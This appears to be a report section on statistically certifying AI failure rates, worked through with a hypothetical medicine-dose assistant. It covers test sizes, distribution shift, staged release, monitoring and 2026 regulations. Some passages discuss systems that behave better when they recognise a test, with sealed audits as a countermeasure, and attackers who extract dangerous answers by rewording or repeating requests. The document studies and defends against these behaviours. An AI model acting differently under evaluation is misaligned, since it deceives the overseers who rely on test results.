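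Testers who want to keep the hourly limit could treat each emergency as one trial. Suppose a car has to brake sharply for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then allows it to fail in one emergency out of a million, and 4.6 million emergencies without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the car meets that limit. Testers could run that many only in a simulator, so the result would depend on how well the simulator matched real streets.

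Proof could reduce the testing further, as it would for the dose assistant if engineers could prove that it makes no errors on adults' doses. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes this approach for computer programs. If a proof covered all but a millionth of real use, about 3,000 trials without a failure in the remainder would support an upper limit of 10⁻⁹ on the overall failure rate at 95% confidence. But nobody can yet define in logical terms what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers cannot yet prove that a system detects pedestrians correctly.

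### What a sound certificate could claim

With these repairs, the developer of a braking system could make a claim such as this one (the figures are invented):

> With 99% confidence, this version of the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in images drawn from this profile of city driving, each altered once by this simulation of glare, scratches and noise.

To support the certificate, testers would draw 4,603 new images of pedestrians from the profile, alter each one once at random, and find that the detector missed none. They would count every miss, including low-confidence misses and misses on images the detector would also have missed unaltered. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains why one alteration per image is enough. If the images are independent, so are the outcomes, and the exact binomial bound applies. Making 1,000 altered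 copies of each image would mostly add correlated trials. The bound holds only for the stated way of altering images, so the certificate would be misleading if the simulated glare were too weak.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a fuller certificate on the same statistical basis. It names the exact configuration, including a language model's prompts, tools and memory, and states the mix of contexts, the failure limit, the confidence level and an expiry date. deVadoss also calculates how much an incorrect mix can matter:

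> error in the failure rate ≤ *D* × (highest rate in any context − lowest rate in any context)

Here *D* is the share of uses that would have to move from one context to another to turn the declared mix into the real one. If the dose company declares that 5% of questions concern children and the real share is 10%, *D* is 0.05. At the earlier failure rates of 1 in 100 for children and 1 in 10,000 for adults, the assistant's failure rate in use will be about 0.0005 higher than on the declared mix, an increase equal to half the limit.

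For systems that may recognise a test, deVadoss suggests a *sealed audit*. The auditor secretly picks a random set of future uses and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list without revealing it. After those uses, the auditor reveals the list and independent judges look for failures. The system can't behave better on the audited uses, because it doesn't know which they are. The audit requires real users, so it would suit a limited pilot better than a test before release. deVadoss has tried it only on synthetic data.

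Even a sound certificate bounds only the average failure rate over many uses. *Right-to-Act* (2026), which proposes checking each AI decision before anyone carries it out, calls Levy and Perl's framework valuable for regulation but treats the individual decision as a separate problem. A car with a certified detector, for example, would still need a way to detect mud covering its camera.

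## From a bounded rate to a decision to deploy

Even with a valid bound of 1 in 1,000 for the dose assistant, the regulator has to decide whether the company may sell it, and on what conditions. The decision depends on how many people will use it, what they will ask, and how the product and its use will change after the test.

### Expected harm at scale

At a million questions a day, a bound of 0.001 permits up to 1,000 dangerous answers on an average day, or 365,000 a year. If *V* is the number of questions a day, *U* the upper bound on the failure rate, and *h* the share of dangerous answers that injure somebody, then

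> expected injuries per day ≤ *V* × *U* × *h*

If 1 dangerous answer in 50 leads to an injury, the bound allows 20 injuries a day. For the bound to allow only one dangerous answer a day, the company would have to show a failure rate of at most one in a million, which takes about 3 million test questions without a failure.

A usage limit is an easier way to control the total number of dangerous answers, though it doesn't change the risk per question. If testing has shown that at most 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerous, a regulator that will tolerate 100 dangerous answers a day can cap the service at 100,000 questions a day until the company demonstrates a lower rate.

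Whether 1,000 dangerous answers a day is too many also depends on what people would do without the assistant. Suppose that people who guess a dose get it dangerously wrong 1 time in 200, and that pharmacists get it dangerously wrong 1 time in 5,000. If 60% of the assistant's users would otherwise have guessed and the rest would have asked a pharmacist, a million questions would have led to 3,080 dangerous doses. The assistant would then prevent about 2,000 a day even at its limit. But if only 10% would have guessed, there would have been 680 dangerous doses, and the assistant could add up to 320 a day. The regulator could ask users in a pilot what they would have done otherwise.

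### Questions from outside the domain

If a share *u* of use falls outside the operational domain and nobody knows how the assistant performs there, the assessor has to count all of it as failures, as with the gaps in a scenario catalogue. The bound on all use is then

> (1 − *u*) × *U* + *u*

With *u* at 1%, this comes to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is 11 times the limit. More than 90% of this total comes from the untested 1%. The company also has to measure *u*. If 30 of 3,000 randomly chosen questions from the logs fall outside the domain, the upper bound on *u* at 95% confidence is about 1.4%.

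A boundary detector that refuses out-of-domain questions can remove most of the increase they cause in the bound. Suppose testers collect 299 out-of-domain questions from a pilot and the detector refuses them all. Testers can then be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of such questions. If *u* is 1%, the assistant answers at most 1 out-of-domain question for every 10,000 questions it receives, and the bound on all use falls to about 0.0011.

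The 299 questions have to be a random sample of the out-of-domain questions users ask. Testers who make up their own tend to choose obvious ones, such as questions about chemotherapy or a dog's medicine. A pregnant woman who asks about ibuprofen without mentioning her pregnancy types the same words as any other adult, so no detector can tell from the text that her question is out of domain. If the domain excludes pregnancy, the assistant has to ask about it before answering.

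### Changed use inside the domain

Even if every question stays inside the domain, the mix can change. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of question *x* in the tested profile, *Q*(*x*) its share in later use, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the assistant answers it dangerously. The failure rates under the two profiles are

> *p*_P = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*) and *p*_Q = Σ *Q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

and the difference between them is

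> *p*_Q − *p*_P = Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) *f*(*x*)

Questions that have become rarer can only lower this sum, so leaving them out gives an upper limit. For the questions that have become more common, *f*(*x*) is at most 1. The difference therefore can't exceed the sum of their increases, which is called the *total variation distance*, TV. This gives the first bound:

> *p*_Q ≤ *p*_P + TV

The second bound applies if no question has become more than *w* times as common. Then *Q*(*x*) ≤ *w* × *P*(*x*) for every question, and so

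> *p*_Q ≤ *w* × *p*_P

Both inequalities hold for the true rates, so a tester can replace *p*_P with its upper bound and keep the same confidence level. deVadoss's formula for an incorrect mix uses the same kind of distance, and it tightens the first bound when the tester knows the highest and lowest failure rates in any context.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use a third measure, the *Hellinger distance* *H*, defined by

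> *H*² = 1 − Σ √(*P*(*x*) *Q*(*x*))

It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. When each trial either fails or doesn't, their bound becomes

> *p*_Q ≤ *p* + 2(1 − *H*²) *s* √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *s*²(1 − 2*p*), where *s*² = *H*²(2 − *H*²)

and *p* is the failure rate under the tested profile. The method treats the model as a black box, and Weber and colleagues applied it to large image classifiers. The next table compares the three bounds for the dose assistant, with *p*_P at 0.001. It assumes that the mix of questions within each group stays the same.

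| Change in use | From TV | From Hellinger distance | From the ratio *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's questions rise from 5% to 10% | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| One medicine rises from 1 question in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0036 | 0.1 |

The ratio works best when a common kind of question becomes somewhat more common, and total variation works best when a rare kind becomes much more common. If both changes happen together, neither bound works well alone, but a combination does. The company sets *w* at 2, which covers the children's questions, and then adds any share of use beyond twice the tested share, which is about 0.001 for the medicine. This gives a bound of 0.003.

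A kind of input that never occurred in the tested profile makes *w* infinite. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an example, a maintenance mode in which one untested combination of inputs stops a program from doing its job. Total variation still gives a useful bound here. If the combination makes up 1 input in 10,000, it adds at most 0.0001 to the failure rate. That is tolerable for the dose assistant, but it is 100 times a limit of one in a million.

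### What the company would have to measure

To apply these bounds, the company has to know how far use has moved, but it can't count every possible question. Comparing the sizes of groups, such as children's questions or questions about one medicine, gives only a minimum for the true distance. For example, if parents switch from tablets to a concentrated syrup while children's questions stay at 5%, a monthly table of ages would show no change. The same problem affects *w*.

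The company could also train a classifier to distinguish this month's questions from the tested ones. If it is right 55% of the time on an equal mixture of the two, the total variation distance is at least 0.10. If it does no better than guessing, the distance may still be above zero, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

Other methods need the same missing number. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines a limit on the size of the shift with a proof of how quickly a model's errors can grow as its inputs change. Somebody has to prescribe that limit or supply a valid upper confidence bound on the size of the shift. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers systems that may decline to answer but must answer some minimum share of cases. It proves that when testers know only a cap on *w*, no valid procedure can certify every system that meets the requirement with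 some margin, however much data they collect. Its practical method instead uses a short list of possible shifts fixed in advance. The simple bound *w* × *p*_P still holds, but using it can lead testers to reject systems that are good enough.

The type of guarantee matters too. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) adds total variation to an error limit for language models that solve reasoning problems. Its guarantee holds on average over the data sets that might have been used to set the model's threshold for answering, so the error rate for a particular data set can exceed the limit. A regulator who wants 95% confidence in one company's product needs a stronger guarantee.

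All three bounds in the table also assume that *f*(*x*) stays the same. If a health authority halves the maximum dose of a drug, some of the assistant's answers become dangerous, even though patients ask the same questions and get the same answers as before. Priye and colleagues tested both kinds of change on software that sorts users' requests by intent and declines doubtful ones. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the share of accepted requests that the software sorted correctly fell to 75%, against a target of 90%. Reweighting the old data raised that share to 93.5%, but the software then accepted only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting couldn't help when the inputs stayed the same and the outcomes changed. With 5% of that kind of change, newly labelled data brought the software back to the target but roughly halved the share of requests it accepted. With 10%, it declined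 every request.

### Testing for a range of profiles

The company can prepare for a change in the mix by asking extra questions during the original test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked this out for nuclear protection systems, which face several classes of demand. If testers run *n*ᵢ trials in class *i* and see no failures, the upper bound for a profile with shares *p*ᵢ is

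> the largest value of (*p*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) × ln(1/α) in any class

In their example, 3,000 trials in five classes support a bound of 0.001 on the tested profile, but only 6 of those trials belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the formula multiplies the bound by 51, to 0.051, while an exact calculation gives a bound of 0.040. Adding 300 trials to that class reduces the worst increase to a factor of about 2.3, which now comes from a different class. Adding 300 trials to every class, 1,500 in total, keeps the original bound for any profile in which no class gains more than 10 percentage points.

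For the dose assistant, suppose questions about children could make up anywhere from 5% to 20% of use. The company needs 600 questions about children and 2,846 about adults, all answered safely. That is about 450 more than an ordinary test, and the bound of 0.001 then holds for any share in that range. Separate bounds for the two groups would take 5,990 questions, but they would support a stronger claim. With the smaller test, the failure rate on questions about children could still be 0.5%.

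Researchers have also tried to reuse old test results after a system's use has changed. Wohlin proposed a method in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, rescaled a worst-case bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs. Bishop's approach is of little use for a neural network, because the network performs nearly the same operations on every input.

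If the company can't predict the change, it has to sample actual use. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for software that decides which possible faults in a power grid need a detailed check. The grid's controller changes the software's operating conditions, so historical data generally don't match them, and certificates based on past data fail as conditions drift. The paper proposes an audit on a fresh sample from operation. The dose assistant could similarly change its own conditions if people who find it good at simple questions start asking it harder ones.

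### People who search for failures

A failure rate averaged over an operational profile doesn't limit which failures a determined person can find. If each try independently finds a failure with probability *q*, the chance of finding at least one in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
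| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If an assistant's failure rate is at the limit, someone who types in random questions from the profile has a 95% chance of getting a dangerous answer within 2,995 tries, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure test. Someone who searches deliberately, rewording questions that don't work, needs far fewer tries. Even repeating the same request can be enough, as it was for most of the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues put to Llama-3.1-8B.

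Limiting each account to 20 questions a day slows such a search. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding falls to 18% a day but still exceeds 99% over a month. An attacker can also open several accounts. The limit mainly gives the company time to notice an account that keeps rewording a refused question.

Testers can statistically bound how often attackers succeed by treating each person's whole attack as one trial. They could recruit people at random from a stated group, such as security students, and give each two hours to extract a dangerous answer. If 299 attackers all fail, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such attackers would succeed. The bound may no longer hold if someone later succeeds and publishes the method, because others can copy it.

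How much this matters depends on how much harm a successful attempt could add. Someone who spends two hours getting the assistant to state a fatal dose could probably have found it in a reference book, so the regulator might accept that risk. If a single success could injure thousands of people, an average failure rate is the wrong basis for the decision.

### Faults that every copy shares

A thousand pharmacists who each make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers will mostly make different mistakes on different days. A thousand copies of an assistant with the same failure rate have the same expected number of failures, but those failures can happen at the same time because every copy makes the same mistake when it receives the same question.

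At a million questions a day and a failure rate of 0.001, independent failures would produce about 940 to 1,060 dangerous answers on most days. Suppose instead that the assistant fails only when its medicine database goes down, which happens on 1 day in 100 and makes 10% of that day's answers dangerous. The average failure rate is still 0.001, but 100,000 people receive a dangerous answer on the day of the outage. If 1 in 50 of those answers causes an injury, hospitals would face 2,000 patients at once.

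A test would probably miss this fault. If the company asks all its test questions in one week, it has a 93% chance of avoiding a bad day and seeing no failures. Questions asked on the same day aren't independent, so each day counts as one trial, and the company would have to spread the questions over 299 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad day.

A regulator can therefore ask for a limit on failures on the worst credible day as well as on the average failure rate. The company can reduce that worst case by making the system refuse to answer when the database is down and by having a separate program check every dose. Installing updates for a few users at a time also keeps a new fault from reaching everyone at once.

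### When an update needs a new test

Because a certificate covers only one version of the assistant, the safe choice is a full retest after every change. That would be slow, and for a small update the company can often do less. It can run the old and new versions on a large set of questions and let a computer find the answers that differ. If the update changes a share *s* of answers, and a share *r* of the changed answers are dangerous, then

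> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *s* × *r*

Suppose the old version answered 7,376 questions without a failure, which supports a bound of 0.0005 on its failure rate at 97.5% confidence. An update changes 2% of answers. The new version's failure rate will stay within 0.001 if at most 2.5% of the changed answers are dangerous. Pharmacists can show this, also at 97.5% confidence, by checking 146 randomly chosen changed answers and finding none dangerous. Together, the two results support the 0.001 bound at 95% confidence.

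If the update changes half the answers, the company would have to mark 3,688 of them, more than the 2,995 that a fresh zero-failure test requires, so it should repeat the full test instead. The comparison works only if an unchanged version gives the same answer every time. Many language models vary their wording at random, so nearly every answer would count as changed unless the company turns that variation off in both the test and the product.

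A filter on updates is useful but doesn't replace this calculation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a retrained model only if the model is predicted to be an improvement. The filter raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average and rejected every update when use hadn't changed. But it doesn't bound the new model's failure rate, so bio-creep remains possible.

### Releasing in stages

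A staged release limits the number of people exposed while the company collects evidence from real use. It could start with 10,000 questions in total, for which the bound allows about 10 dangerous answers. Pharmacists mark a random 3,000 of the answers. If they find no failures, the bound of 0.001 applies to real use in the pilot, and the company can move on to 100,000 questions. If pharmacists then mark 30,000 of those answers and find no failures, the bound would fall to 0.0001. The service could then grow to a million questions a day with at most 100 dangerous answers a day.

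If the assistant's true rate is 0.0005, the pharmacists would find about 15 dangerous answers among the 30,000, and the bound would be about 0.0008. With a million questions a day, the assistant could then give up to 800 dangerous answers daily, so the regulator would have to either limit the service to fewer questions or accept more harm. The pharmacists would also need about 2,500 hours to mark the 30,000 answers.

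Littlewood and Strigini listed similar choices in 2011 for software whose reliability nobody can demonstrate before deployment. Its operators can deploy it with limited confidence or not deploy it. The requirement could also be less strict at first, but Littlewood and Strigini want people to debate that openly as a question of acceptable risk instead of overstating the technical evidence. A staged release makes a less strict initial requirement easier to defend, because few people are exposed while it applies.

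But early users may differ from later ones. Volunteers for a pilot are probably younger and better at typing than the public. The company should invite people at random or compare the two groups' questions before it expands.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the company can have pharmacists mark 100 randomly chosen answers a day and calculate a new upper bound each month. Thirty days without a failure would again support a bound of 0.001, this time for that month's questions. If the company wants to act on the results daily, it should use a sequential method.

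A large increase in the failure rate is quick to detect. If the rate jumps to 1 in 100, a daily sample of 100 answers has a 63% chance of including a dangerous one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. In those three days, at a million questions a day, 30,000 people would receive dangerous answers. A smaller increase takes much longer to detect. To distinguish a rate of 0.002 from 0.001, the company could mark 10,000 answers and raise the alarm if 16 or more are dangerous. It would have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting the doubled rate. Marking that many answers would take 100 days, during which the doubled rate would produce 200,000 dangerous answers. Priye and colleagues also found small changes hard to detect. Within 2,000 checks, their monitor caught only 11.3% of changes in which outcomes shifted by 2.5%.

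Signals that need no human marking can supplement the marked sample. *SHIFT-JEV* found that detectors based on a model's confidence or its internal representations missed every change in how common each class of case was. A standard chi-squared test on the model's decisions caught 95–99% of the affected streams. The dose company could count how often the assistant recommends each medicine or refuses to answer, and investigate any sudden change. These counts show that use has changed, but not whether more answers are dangerous.

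User reports reveal specific faults faster than a small random sample does. Suppose the assistant is always wrong about one syrup that comes up in 1 question in 10,000. At a million questions a day, 100 people a day get the wrong dose, but a daily sample of 100 answers will include the syrup only once in 100 days on average. If 1 in 100 affected users complains, the company will receive about seven complaints about it in the first week. Complaints are a poor measure of the overall failure rate, because most people don't notice a wrong answer and the number who complain depends on publicity.

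### Vehicle and medical rules in 2026

The UN rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 combine approval before release with checks afterwards. UN News reported that manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life and must monitor the vehicle's performance on the road. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report "critical and significant occurrences". Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences. A regulator would also need the hours or miles driven to turn these reports into a failure rate.

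The details of system updates are unfinished. A May 2026 list of future work on GlobalAutoRegs includes them, along with thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring. China is preparing mandatory standards for vehicles that drive themselves in some or most conditions. These will be based on Global Technical Regulation No. 26 but contain more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The objection period for the companion UN Regulation runs until January 2027. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the two texts a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

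Medical regulators have gone further on updates. A US law of December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The dose company's plan could include the comparison of old and new answers, and fix the number of questions and the pass rule beforehand. The law doesn't require an upper bound on a failure rate, so the regulator would have to ask for one.

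Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider decided on it in advance and described it in the technical documentation, but other substantial modifications do. Once the postponed duties begin, the Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. EU law on medical devices already requires both.

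### A wording for the certificate

The certificate should state these conditions next to the number, since a buyer who sees only "1 in 1,000" will probably apply it to any question from anyone. DNV recommends a conditional claim, which gives the bound "under these assumptions" so that others can examine and challenge them. For the dose assistant, with invented figures, it could read:

> With 95% confidence, version 4.2 of this assistant gives a dangerous answer, as defined in Annex B, to at most 1 question in 1,000. This claim applies to questions in English about the 200 medicines in Annex A, when 5% to 20% of them concern children and the mix within each age group matches the profile of 1 September 2026. An independent laboratory drew 600 new questions about children and 2,846 about adults from that profile, and pharmacists found no dangerous answers. The company filed the pass rule before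 the test, and this was its first official attempt with this version. The claim assumes that the pharmacists recognised every dangerous answer, that the trials were independent, and that the assistant behaves in use as it did in the test. It does not cover questions outside the domain, people who deliberately seek dangerous answers, or the failure rate for any single group of patients. The company may answer up to 100,000 questions a day. At that volume, the claim is consistent with up to 100 dangerous answers on an average day, and one fault may cause many of them at once. The company must refuse questions outside the domain, have pharmacists mark 100 random answers a day, and report every injury it learns of. This certificate ends on 1 March 2027, or sooner if the company changes the assistant without the update test in Annex C, if use leaves the stated range, or if the daily samples trigger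 the alarm in Annex D.
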